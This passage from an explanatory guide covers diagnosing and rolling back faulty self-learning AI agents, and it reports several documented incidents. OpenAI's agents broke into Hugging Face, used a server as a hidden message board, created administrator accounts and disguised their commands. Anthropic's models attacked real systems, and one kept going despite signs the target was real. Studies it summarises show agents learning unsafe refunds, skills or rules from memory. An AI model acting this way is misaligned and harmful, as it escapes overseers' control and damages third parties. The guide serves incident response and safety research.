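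OpenAI's agents were a stronger case for a shutdown. On June 27, a week before the server failed, an alert led responders to agents that were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Yet no customer depended on the test, and a break-in elsewhere could do harm that OpenAI could not reverse. Fortune (2026) reports that commentators later asked why the company had not stopped the test once it discovered the message board.

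OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. When a severe alert occurs, it now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is a sensible default when a pause causes little disruption. If many people rely on the agent, the operator could use those 30 minutes to switch them to the baseline version instead.

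### Copies and shared memory

Stopping one agent may leave the same fault running elsewhere. The retailer might use one memory store for its chat and email agents, and a marketing agent might read the customer summaries. If the retailer stops only the chat agent, the email agent will keep writing the 45-day figure into the shared store. Blocking writes at the store prevents both agents from adding it. The retailer then needs a list of everything that has read from the store, since the marketing agent may have copied the figure into its own notes.

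The same applies to weights. The list should include every saved checkpoint, every running copy, and any model trained from the faulty one or on its output. By July 23, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the break-in and locking down their weights. On July 29, it found another, little-used checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too. It also stopped training and running models derived from the main one.

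Agents can also share information in places that nobody set up as memory. OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On July 19, before this cleanup, agents running a different model had found secret key material and code that earlier agents left in the server's cache, and had used them to regain administrator access. An operator should search every place where one agent can write and another can read, such as shared folders, caches and comments on tickets.

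### What standard incident response adds

Computer security teams already have procedures for much of this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its main incident response guide in April 2025 as SP 800-61 Revision 3. It treats incident response as part of year-round risk management across six areas: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST advises organisations to preserve the integrity of incident data, keep a record of its origin, and record what investigators do. It also advises checking backups before restoring from them and confirming afterwards that the system works normally.

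The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, adapted such procedures to AI in its *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025). The framework adds evidence that a security team might otherwise overlook, including prompts, tool calls and changes to an agent's memory. It also covers attacks specific to AI, such as memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false records for an agent to read later.

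These procedures don't fully fit a learning agent. They are mainly designed for attacks, and the retailer has no intruder to remove. Checking a backup is also harder, because a matching hash shows only that nobody has altered the snapshot since the operator saved it. The agent may have learned the rule before then, so the operator has to test how the restored agent behaves.

Even after a clean copy is back in service, learning should stay off until somebody has found and fixed the cause. Otherwise, the restored agent may draw the same wrong lesson from the same kind of event.

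### How long the 2026 investigations took

The investigations that AI companies published in 2026 indicate how long it can take to work out what an agent did. None involved an agent that learned from live use after release. OpenAI traced its agents' behaviour to habits the models had picked up in training. In each of the four break-ins that Anthropic reported, models were attempting a security exercise without help from other agents. The accounts are useful evidence about searching logs, but not about repairing an agent that updates itself.

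| Incident | When it happened | When the company identified it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | 9 days from the start |
| The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | July 24 | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |

OpenAI had earlier clues. Its agents posted their first message on the server on May 12, and an internal team noticed such activity around May 26. But OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only after Hugging Face announced it on July 16. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.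 Neither company's records alone would have shown the whole chain of events.

Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The team had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

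The records had gaps even for the period in scope. OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts after the investigators pointed out that the earlier one was incomplete, but a small part of the activity was still missing. They also had to reconstruct message times. There was far too much text for them to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

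In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, for example by running a different command from the one shown. All the cases METR saw were small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without an independent record of which commands ran.

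Anthropic's first search was much faster. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, identified three incidents the next day, and notified the affected organisations on July 27. The transcripts already existed, but nobody had monitored them in real time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had generally run automated reviews only after tests finished, and only on a sample of evaluation transcripts. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents either.

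Anthropic's quick search, in which an AI agent looked for tests that might have had internet access, missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering files for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, as it reported in September. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found no other cases as severe. An operator could avoid this kind of gap by listing the sessions from version records before asking a model to search them.

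Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it concluded from the models' written reasoning that they had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. Researchers later restarted the models at various points in the saved transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. One model, Mythos 5, kept attacking even when signs that its target was real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

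Such experiments require the exact model as well as the transcript, so an operator should keep the faulty version after replacing it. Investigators may also need the training data. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to be able to search it for similar incidents and test how removing parts of it changes a model's behaviour.

### Reporting and log-keeping duties

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act also requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. If a system keeps learning after release, Article 15 requires its developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into it as inputs.

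Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A rollback that overwrites the only copy of the faulty state could break this rule.

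These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under that timetable, Articles 12 and 15 do not yet apply. Article 73 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it has little practical effect until then. Separately, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay since August 2025.

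California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents are defined narrowly and include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. SB 53 has no general rule on keeping agents' logs. Neither law would require the retailer to report the wrong refunds or to keep the records that explain them.

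## Dating the change: which version first behaved differently

Once learning is off and the evidence is saved, the retailer can work out when the agent started getting refunds wrong. The date shows which snapshots predate the fault and which customers may have been given a wrong answer. It also narrows the search for a cause from six weeks of events to whatever changed between two consecutive versions.

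Sometimes the operator can find the date quickly in the memory log. The retailer could search it for "45 days" and find the late-parcel note and the merge that followed. This works only if the change is in readable text and someone knows which words to search for. If the fault is in the weights, or the only clue is a complaint that the agent has become "too generous", the operator has to run old versions and compare how they behave.

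### From a complaint to a failure rate

The retailer needs to replace "generosity", which software can't measure, with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent applied the 30-day limit correctly. It then needs to give every version the same test tasks. These should include returns made before and after the limit, because an agent that refused every return would get a perfect score if all of them were late.

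A scoring rule marks each run as a pass or a failure, and the version's failure rate is the share of its runs that fail. A short program that reads the refund decision is a safer scorer than a language model, because the model may change too, and a stricter one would make an unchanged agent look worse. One run per task isn't enough, because even identical agents can get different results. Every run should start from a fresh copy of the saved version with learning off, or a note from one run could affect the next.

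Before searching the saved versions, the operator should test the known-good baseline and the latest version. If the latest version passes, the tests don't detect the reported problem. If the baseline now fails, something outside the saved state has probably changed, and the search won't find it.

### Halving the range

Suppose the retailer retrains its support model on live conversations and has saved 1,000 versions, about seven months' worth at Cursor's pace. Bisection starts by testing the middle version. If that version is bad, the change happened there or earlier, and if it is good, the change came later. Each test halves the range, so finding the first bad version among 1,000 takes about 10 tests. An operator that has deleted some of its checkpoints can narrow the date only to the gap between two that it kept.

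Programmers use the same method to find the change that broke a piece of software, usually with a test that always fails on a bad version. An agent's faults are often less regular. Say that versions before the change get 2% of returns wrong and versions after it get 10% wrong. The retailer runs each tested version 200 times and calls it bad if it fails 10 or more times. A good version should fail about four times and a bad one about 20, but either can be unlucky. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each mistake:

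P(good version judged bad) = 1 − Σ C(200, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(200 − *k*) = 0.75%

P(bad version judged good) = Σ C(200, *k*) × 0.10^*k* × 0.90^(200 − *k*) = 0.35%

Both sums run from *k* = 0 to 9, and C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs fail. Ten rounds need 2,000 runs, compared with 200,000 for testing every version.

These small errors add up, because one wrong verdict sends the search into the wrong half of the range. If five of the ten tested versions are good and five are bad, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is 5.4%. If all ten are good, it is 7.2%. The number of runs makes a large difference:

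| Runs per version | Failures that count as "bad" | Good version judged bad | Bad version judged good | Ten-round search goes wrong | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 or more | 5.1% | 2.4% | 32% | 1,000 |
| 200 | 10 or more | 0.75% | 0.35% | 5.4% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 15 or more | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.9% | 3,000 |

The operator can check for a wrong verdict by retesting the version the search identified as the first bad one and the version just before it. If the search misjudges a good version as bad, every version it tests afterwards is good, so it identifies the misjudged version as the first bad one. If it misjudges a bad version as good, it identifies the version straight after that one. At 200 runs per version, the check adds only 400 runs, and it misses a single wrong verdict only if the same version is misjudged again.

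Plain bisection also wastes information, since 10 failures and 25 failures both count as "bad". Johnston and Nickell (2021), in *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding*, proposed a Bayesian search for software tests that fail at random. It gives each version a probability of being the first bad one and updates these probabilities as results come in. With the rates above, a failure makes the odds that the tested version is already bad five times higher (0.10/0.02), while a pass lowers them by only 8% (0.90/0.98). The search then picks the next version to test, and later runs can correct for misleading early results. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, another paper from Google, reports that this kind of search locates faulty changes more accurately than traditional bisection. hauntsaninja (2026), in *Git Bayesect*, presents a tool that works even if the two failure rates are unknown in advance.

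Information theory limits the savings. Picking out one version in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, the equivalent of ten reliable yes-or-no answers, and at these failure rates a single run supplies at most 0.0225 bits. Even an ideal search would therefore need roughly 440 runs. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) gives the general rule that the number of runs grows as log(*n*)/*ε*², where *n* is the number of versions and *ε* is how finely the search must tell failure rates apart. Halving *ε* therefore quadruples the runs, while doubling the number of versions adds relatively few.

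The search can be shorter if the operator has some idea of when faults usually begin. *BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,172 bug reports from three large software projects. On average, half of the faulty changes lay in the most recent 0.69% of the project's history when somebody reported the bug. Splitting the range by probability instead of by number of versions cut the number of rounds by about 26%. An operator could do the same using its own record of how long past faults went unnoticed. Figures from software projects would be a poor substitute for that record when faults look like normal service.

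### When bisection fails

Bisection works only if every version before the change is good and every later one is bad. A self-updating agent can violate this condition in several ways.

The fault may grow gradually. If failures rise from 2% to 10% over hundreds of small updates, bisection will still pick out a version, but there will be nothing special about it. Testing ten evenly spaced versions first takes another 2,000 runs and shows whether the rate rose suddenly or gradually. If it rose gradually, the operator can look for the version where it crossed a chosen limit, such as 6%. Gretta and Price's algorithm does this, and requires only that the failure rate never falls from one version to the next.

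A fault can also disappear and return, for example if a user deletes the 45-day rule and the merging routine writes it again. Bisection would then find one of the dates on which the fault appeared, but not necessarily the earliest.

Other faults appear only under certain conditions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a bug that affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. From then on, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Tests that always opened a new session would not have detected the bug in any version. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex did worse the more often its software had summarised a session to free up space. To catch such faults, some test tasks should start from saved sessions that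 are already long or have been idle.

If a newer version is better at recognising tests, it may score well on them while its behaviour with customers gets worse. Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 show that a model's behaviour can depend on cues that it is being tested. The operator can check for this by comparing a version's failure rate in tests with its rate in live conversations of the same kind. If the two rates differ widely, the operator can't use test results to date the change.

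Live conversations can supply the date themselves through a cumulative-sum chart, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954. Software scores each conversation as it would a test and keeps a running total. The points come from the two failure rates. A failure adds ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61, and a pass subtracts ln(0.98/0.90) = 0.085, a ratio of about 19 to 1. In round numbers:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ)

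where *S*ₜ is the total after conversation *t*, and *x*ₜ is 19 for a failure and −1 for a pass. At a failure rate of 2%, the total tends to drift down by 0.6 points per conversation, so it keeps returning to zero. At 10%, it climbs by one point per conversation. An alarm set at 80 points would go off about 80 conversations after the change, on average, with less than one false alarm per 15,000 conversations. The last time the total stood at zero is an estimate of when the change happened.

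The chart can mislead if customers' requests change. After Christmas, more people ask about late returns, and the total could climb even though the agent is the same. Rerunning real past conversations avoids this because every version gets the same requests. The operator restores each conversation up to the point where the agent had to decide, supplies the recorded tool results, and scores the next reply. The operator should stop there, since the customer's next recorded message responds to the original agent. Real conversations also look less like tests than invented ones, although a model may still detect that the dates are old.

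### Was it learning or something else?

The date when behaviour changed doesn't show which part of the agent caused it, since an operator may update the memory, weights and prompts in the same week. To separate their effects, the operator can swap one component at a time, for example by running the old weights with the new memory and then the new weights with the old memory, while keeping everything else fixed.

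| Weights | Memory | Result if memory is at fault | Result if weights are at fault | Result if only the combination fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Old | New | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| New | Old | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| New | New | Fail | Fail | Fail |

If both mixed versions fail, each component may be faulty on its own, for example if the 45-day conversations had also reached the training data. Repairing only one would then not be enough. A mixed version can also fail because its parts are incompatible, as when the old model can't read notes in a new format. The operator should check that each mixed version can still perform ordinary tasks before attributing the failure to either component.

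The same method works for prompts, tools and servers. These deserve a test early on, because an agent's behaviour can change without any learning at all. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models:

- From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic made this more common on August 29, and two days later the share peaked at 16%.
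- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- An update to the code that picks each next word exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most likely word from consideration.

Loading older weights onto the same servers would not have fixed any of these. Bisection would also have been difficult, because the compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company said it would run more sensitive evaluations, and run them continuously on the live systems. If an agent had been learning during those weeks, it could have saved notes from garbled answers, and those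 notes would have remained after the bugs were fixed.

The April 2026 account describes three changes to the harness of Claude Code and related products. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced the bug in idle sessions, and on April 16 it added a prompt instruction limiting the length of replies. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, uneven decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations.

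The length limit had passed several weeks of testing before release. Anthropic found its effect later by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. The limit had hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might have missed the problem.

An investigation can also end without finding one main cause. After complaints about Codex in autumn 2025, OpenAI's team compared versions of its command-line program, types of hardware, and two months of prompt changes. Tibo reports that the team found several smaller causes instead, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

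### Detecting a change in someone else's model

If the retailer rents its model from a provider, it can't swap the weights or inspect the servers. But it can regularly send the model the same short prompt, without the agent's memory or instructions, and check whether the answers change.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" and requested one token, a word or part of a word, in reply. They also asked for the log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each of the leading candidates. These numbers vary slightly even when the model is the same, so the test averages ten replies from each date and measures the gap:

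*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *n* is the number of candidate tokens, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are token *i*'s average log probabilities on the two dates. The software then shuffles the 20 replies between the dates many times. If shuffling rarely produces a gap as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

On 290 altered versions of five open models, the method had an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher reading than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scoring answers to 100 algebra questions gave an AUC of 0.878, but hourly checks would cost $332 a year, compared with 14 cents for the method. The team also monitored 189 live services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes confirmed one. The team suggests cumulative-sum charts as a possible improvement but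 did not test them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from the text of replies alone. The method doesn't need log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the services that the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. Comparing three replies to each of five such prompts with 50 earlier replies per prompt gave an AUC of about 0.9, and 0.87 for models altered by a single training step. Over 23 days, the team monitored 53 live services and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected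 requests to a different model.

Longer outputs can serve the same purpose. *You've Changed* (2025) compares text samples generated on different dates using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. This method can also detect subtle prompt injection, in which someone adds extra instructions to the model's input.

If the readings jump on the day the retailer's failure rate rose, a change by the provider is an obvious possible cause. But the log-probability test can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and neither it nor the tied-token test shows whether the change affects refunds. Steady readings don't completely rule out a change to the model, because small adapter updates are hard to detect. In one small model, a single step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full training.

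## Finding the cause of the change

Suppose the dating tests show that, between Tuesday's snapshot and Wednesday's, the retailer's agent began quoting 45 days. In those 24 hours the agent saved eleven notes, the clean-up routine merged several of them, and a training run may have used the day's conversations. The retailer still has to find out which of these produced the 45-day rule, because removing the wrong one would leave the fault in place.

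### How learning goes wrong

The retailer's agent drew too broad a rule from an accurate record of a supervisor allowing a return on day 44. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested how seven language models use this kind of experience. It gave them a memory of past actions and the feedback those actions had earned, in 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. On average, the models made an unsafe choice in 71.8% of cases, typically by repeating actions that had earned good feedback, even when this hurt the customer or the business. Without the memory, no model made an unsafe choice in any case. Telling the models to treat memories as reference material and decide for themselves lowered the rate to 51.4%.

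In a longer run, an agent handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service and took the same ten-question safety test every ten rounds. Its results were steady until round 60, when they collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request after round 50 and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

A true experience can also make an agent too strict. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED, a defence that watches an agent, learns from attacks on it and writes security rules for later sessions. In one attack that they let succeed, hidden text persuaded the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. SED recognised the attack but tended to write a rule against adding people at all. With that lesson in memory, the agent completed only 18 of 50 legitimate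 requests to add or invite someone, compared with all 50 without it. The original attack failed every time and unrelated tasks went as well as before, so an operator who tested only security would have seen nothing wrong. SED also sometimes mistook ordinary requests for attacks, so such a rule can appear without an attacker.

Sometimes the content itself is bad. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, ran agents through 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. Blocks of malicious requests alternated with ordinary work, and each sequence ended with three ordinary tasks in a new session. Only the agent's library of saved skills carried over from task to task. The team tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for learning skills. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 loaded one in the new session, and 15 did harm there without being asked to. Across the combinations, harm occurred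 in 13.1% of the new-session tasks. When the team replaced the malicious requests with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5%, and it was near zero for agents with learning switched off. Most of the harm therefore depended on both the malicious content and a learning method that kept it.

Outside material can have the same effect. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The model that refused most often did so 7.3% of the time.

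Finally, parts that are harmless separately can cause a fault when combined. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, software spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for programming tasks. The winning workflow made three independent attempts at each task and combined them into one answer, which sounds like an ordinary quality check. But the agent's refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final step favoured detailed answers, and when the request was harmful, the most detailed attempt could also be the most dangerous. OpenAI suspected a similar interaction in the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

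### Following the records back

When the change is in the agent's memory or harness, the search starts with one bad action, such as approving a late return. The session log shows which memories the agent read before that action, and each memory's provenance record lists the sources it was derived from. The investigator follows these links back and compares each record with its sources, looking for the step where accurate input produced inaccurate output.

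| Record | What it states | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Support ticket | A supervisor allowed a return on day 44 | Yes |
| Agent's note | Returns are acceptable up to 45 days | No |
| Merged rule | The refund window is 45 days | No |
| Customer summary | The agent told the customer 45 days | Yes, but it repeats the error |

In this case the error entered when the agent wrote the note, and it carried over into the later records. Following the same links forward from the note will later show what else has to be repaired.

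A bad record is not always the cause of a bad action. Mao and colleagues split the path to harm into three steps: the agent writes an unsafe skill, a later task loads it, and the agent follows it. One learning method, used with the agent OpenClaw, wrote very broad unsafe skills, but no task in the new session loaded them, and the method caused no harm there. An investigator who searched only the stored files would have blamed those skills. The retailer should delete such a record but keep looking for the cause.

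The source may also be a prompt, a tool description or an outdated help page. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon that searches all of these. It looks for conversations in which a user corrected the agent, rephrased a question or gave up. A language model then reads the record backwards from the final reply and identifies the step where the error began. A second model opens the suspect file and checks whether its content is wrong or missing. On 60 synthetic failures, the system found the right step 72.7% of the time, and 82% of its fixes worked. These failures were short, at most 16 steps each. The method also relies on the agent's written reasoning to identify which source the agent used, and Anthropic's first explanation of its 2026 incidents went wrong because it relied on such reasoning.

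### Testing a suspect

A log shows what happened before a mistake but doesn't establish what caused it. For example, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined 9,199 runs in which an attack on an agent had succeeded. In 84.9% of these runs, the attack had arrived through the response of an outside service, but 84.6% of the tasks in the test set delivered their attack that way. After adjusting for other differences, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that either outside services or local files were more dangerous.

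The retailer could make the same mistake with a note on how to greet customers, because the agent loads the note in every session and it therefore precedes every wrong refund.

To separate a cause from a bystander, the investigator has to intervene. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose freezing the agent at a saved point, changing only the suspect part of what it has read, and letting it continue. For the retailer, that would go as follows:

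1. Restore the memory store and the session to the moment before the agent decided on a late return, in an isolated copy that can't pay real refunds.
2. Run the agent with nothing changed, to confirm that the fault appears.
3. Remove the suspect record and everything derived from it, and run the agent again.
4. Compare the failure rates over enough runs to rule out chance.

Without the unchanged run, the retailer can't tell whether removing the record helped or restarting the agent did. Removing the record also shortens the prompt, which may change the answer by itself, so a fairer comparison replaces the record with neutral text of the same length. The retailer can also replace the record with an accurate note saying that a supervisor made one exception. If the agent then applies the 30-day limit, the problem was how it wrote the original note. Otherwise, the problem is how it uses notes.

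Restoring a run to an exact moment is hard because a snapshot can leave out something that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took 24 saved states from a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. They would have missed the problem if they had compared the copies only with each other, or compared only final results, which were the same in every run.

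*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 70 of 94 coding-agent runs replayed exactly. The other 24 printed values that differ each time, such as random tokens, and half of them had diverged by about step 17. Investigators can sometimes manage without exact replays by comparing failure rates over many inexact ones, but the replays in which nothing was changed then need to fail about as often as the original agent did.

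Records outside the agent's edited history can also contradict it. If the retailer deletes the note but leaves a payment record showing a refund on day 44, the agent sees an unexplained exception and may infer its own explanation. Restoring the agent to a point before the note first affected it is cleaner.

#### When two records hide each other

Removing one record at a time fails when two records can each cause the fault. Suppose a returning customer's session loads both the merged rule and an old summary that mentions 45 days:

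| Records in the session | What the agent quotes |
|---|---|
| Rule and summary | 45 days |
| Summary only | 45 days |
| Rule only | 45 days |
| Neither | 30 days |

When a rule and a summary can each cause the fault, deleting only one leaves the fault in place, so neither appears to be the cause. The investigator should remove all the suspected records together and, if the fault disappears, restore each one alone. Any record that brings the fault back is sufficient to cause it.

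*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that divides the responsibility between interacting steps using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It averages what each item adds over every order in which the items could join. If *v* is 1 when the agent quotes 45 days and 0 when it doesn't, the rule's share is:

½ × [*v*(rule) − *v*(neither)] + ½ × [*v*(both) − *v*(summary)] = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

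The summary gets the other half. However, two records that cause the fault only in combination would also get half each, and they need a different repair, because removing either one would be enough. The two cases look different in the table of results but have the same Shapley values. A full calculation also requires testing every combination of suspect records, and 20 records have over a million, so the usual shortcut is to test a sample.

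### How accurate is automated diagnosis?

Reading hundreds of long logs to find the cause of a failure is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label the decisive error in 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took 84 hours, and the experts were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. The team then asked language models to find the agent and the step responsible. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. On the longest logs, with around 100 steps or more, accuracy for the step was close to zero.

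Later methods have improved on this. In a comparison from October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) has the best results for finding the right step. Its software maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, traces the error back through the map, and identifies loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. The following results come from the same 184 runs, 58 by a hand-built team of agents and 126 by automatically generated teams. None of the methods was given the correct answer to the task. Two earlier methods, not shown, were slightly better at identifying the right agent in the generated teams.

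| Method | Hand-built: right agent | Hand-built: right step | Generated: right agent | Generated: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, whole log at once | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, one step at a time | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Both teams used GPT-4o, now an old model, but Liao and colleagues got no better results from three newer open models. Their software asks the model to judge whether a correction would have saved the task, without rerunning anything to check. The benchmark then compares the resulting choice with the experts' opinion.

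A method can score well on such labels without reading anything. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step matched the label 67 to 96% of the time in their tests. In most of the failures, the agent gave up, and the convention was to label the point where it did. When they replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents, only 66 (11.1%) had a step that provably made the goal unreachable. On those 66, the last-step rule did little better than chance. Several published methods still clearly outperform the rule on other test sets.

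One way to get reliable labels is to cause failures deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), the Who&When Pro benchmark contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by inserting a single error into a successful run, keeping only the cases in which the error changed the outcome. The cause of each failure is therefore known, although an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent made naturally.

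Another way is to score a diagnosis by whether it works. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online shop, with refunds, recalls and damaged stock. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, makes the replacement, and lets the original agent finish the task five times. It also does this five times with the agent's own action, as a placebo:

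causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points on 62 failures that averaged 66 steps each. This is far more encouraging than the step accuracies above, partly because any correction that works counts, even if an expert would have chosen a different step. That also makes the score an imperfect measure of finding causes, since a good action late in the run can rescue a task that went wrong much earlier. Five of the failures weren't corrected by any model. *CausalFlow* (2026) reports that, depending on the benchmark, 68 to 84% of the steps its own method identified as causes had a correction that turned the failure into a success.

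The retailer can reasonably use a language model to read the logs and list possible causes. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving agents' harnesses, reports that reading a log identifies the kind of failure much more reliably than the failing step, and that locating the step requires running the agent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the hand-built team, reading the whole log came within five steps of the right one 43% of the time. An investigator can replay all ten or so steps in that range.

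### When the change is in the weights

If the model learned the 45-day rule through a training run, there is no note of it for the investigator to read. The investigator knows from the dating tests which update introduced the rule, and from the training record which conversations that update used, but there may be thousands of them. The direct test is to go back to the previous checkpoint and repeat the update without the suspect conversations, but doing this separately for each conversation is not feasible.

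Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the idea from statistics to machine learning. Training minimises the model's loss, a number that is high when the model finds a piece of text unlikely. If a model trained on *n* examples had never seen example *z*, its loss on some answer of interest would change by about:

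Δ*L*(answer) ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Each ∇*L* is a gradient, a list of how much the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. *H* is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient of the total loss changes as the parameters change. If the answer being traced is "You have 45 days", a large positive result means that removing *z* would make this answer less likely, so *z* helped to teach it.

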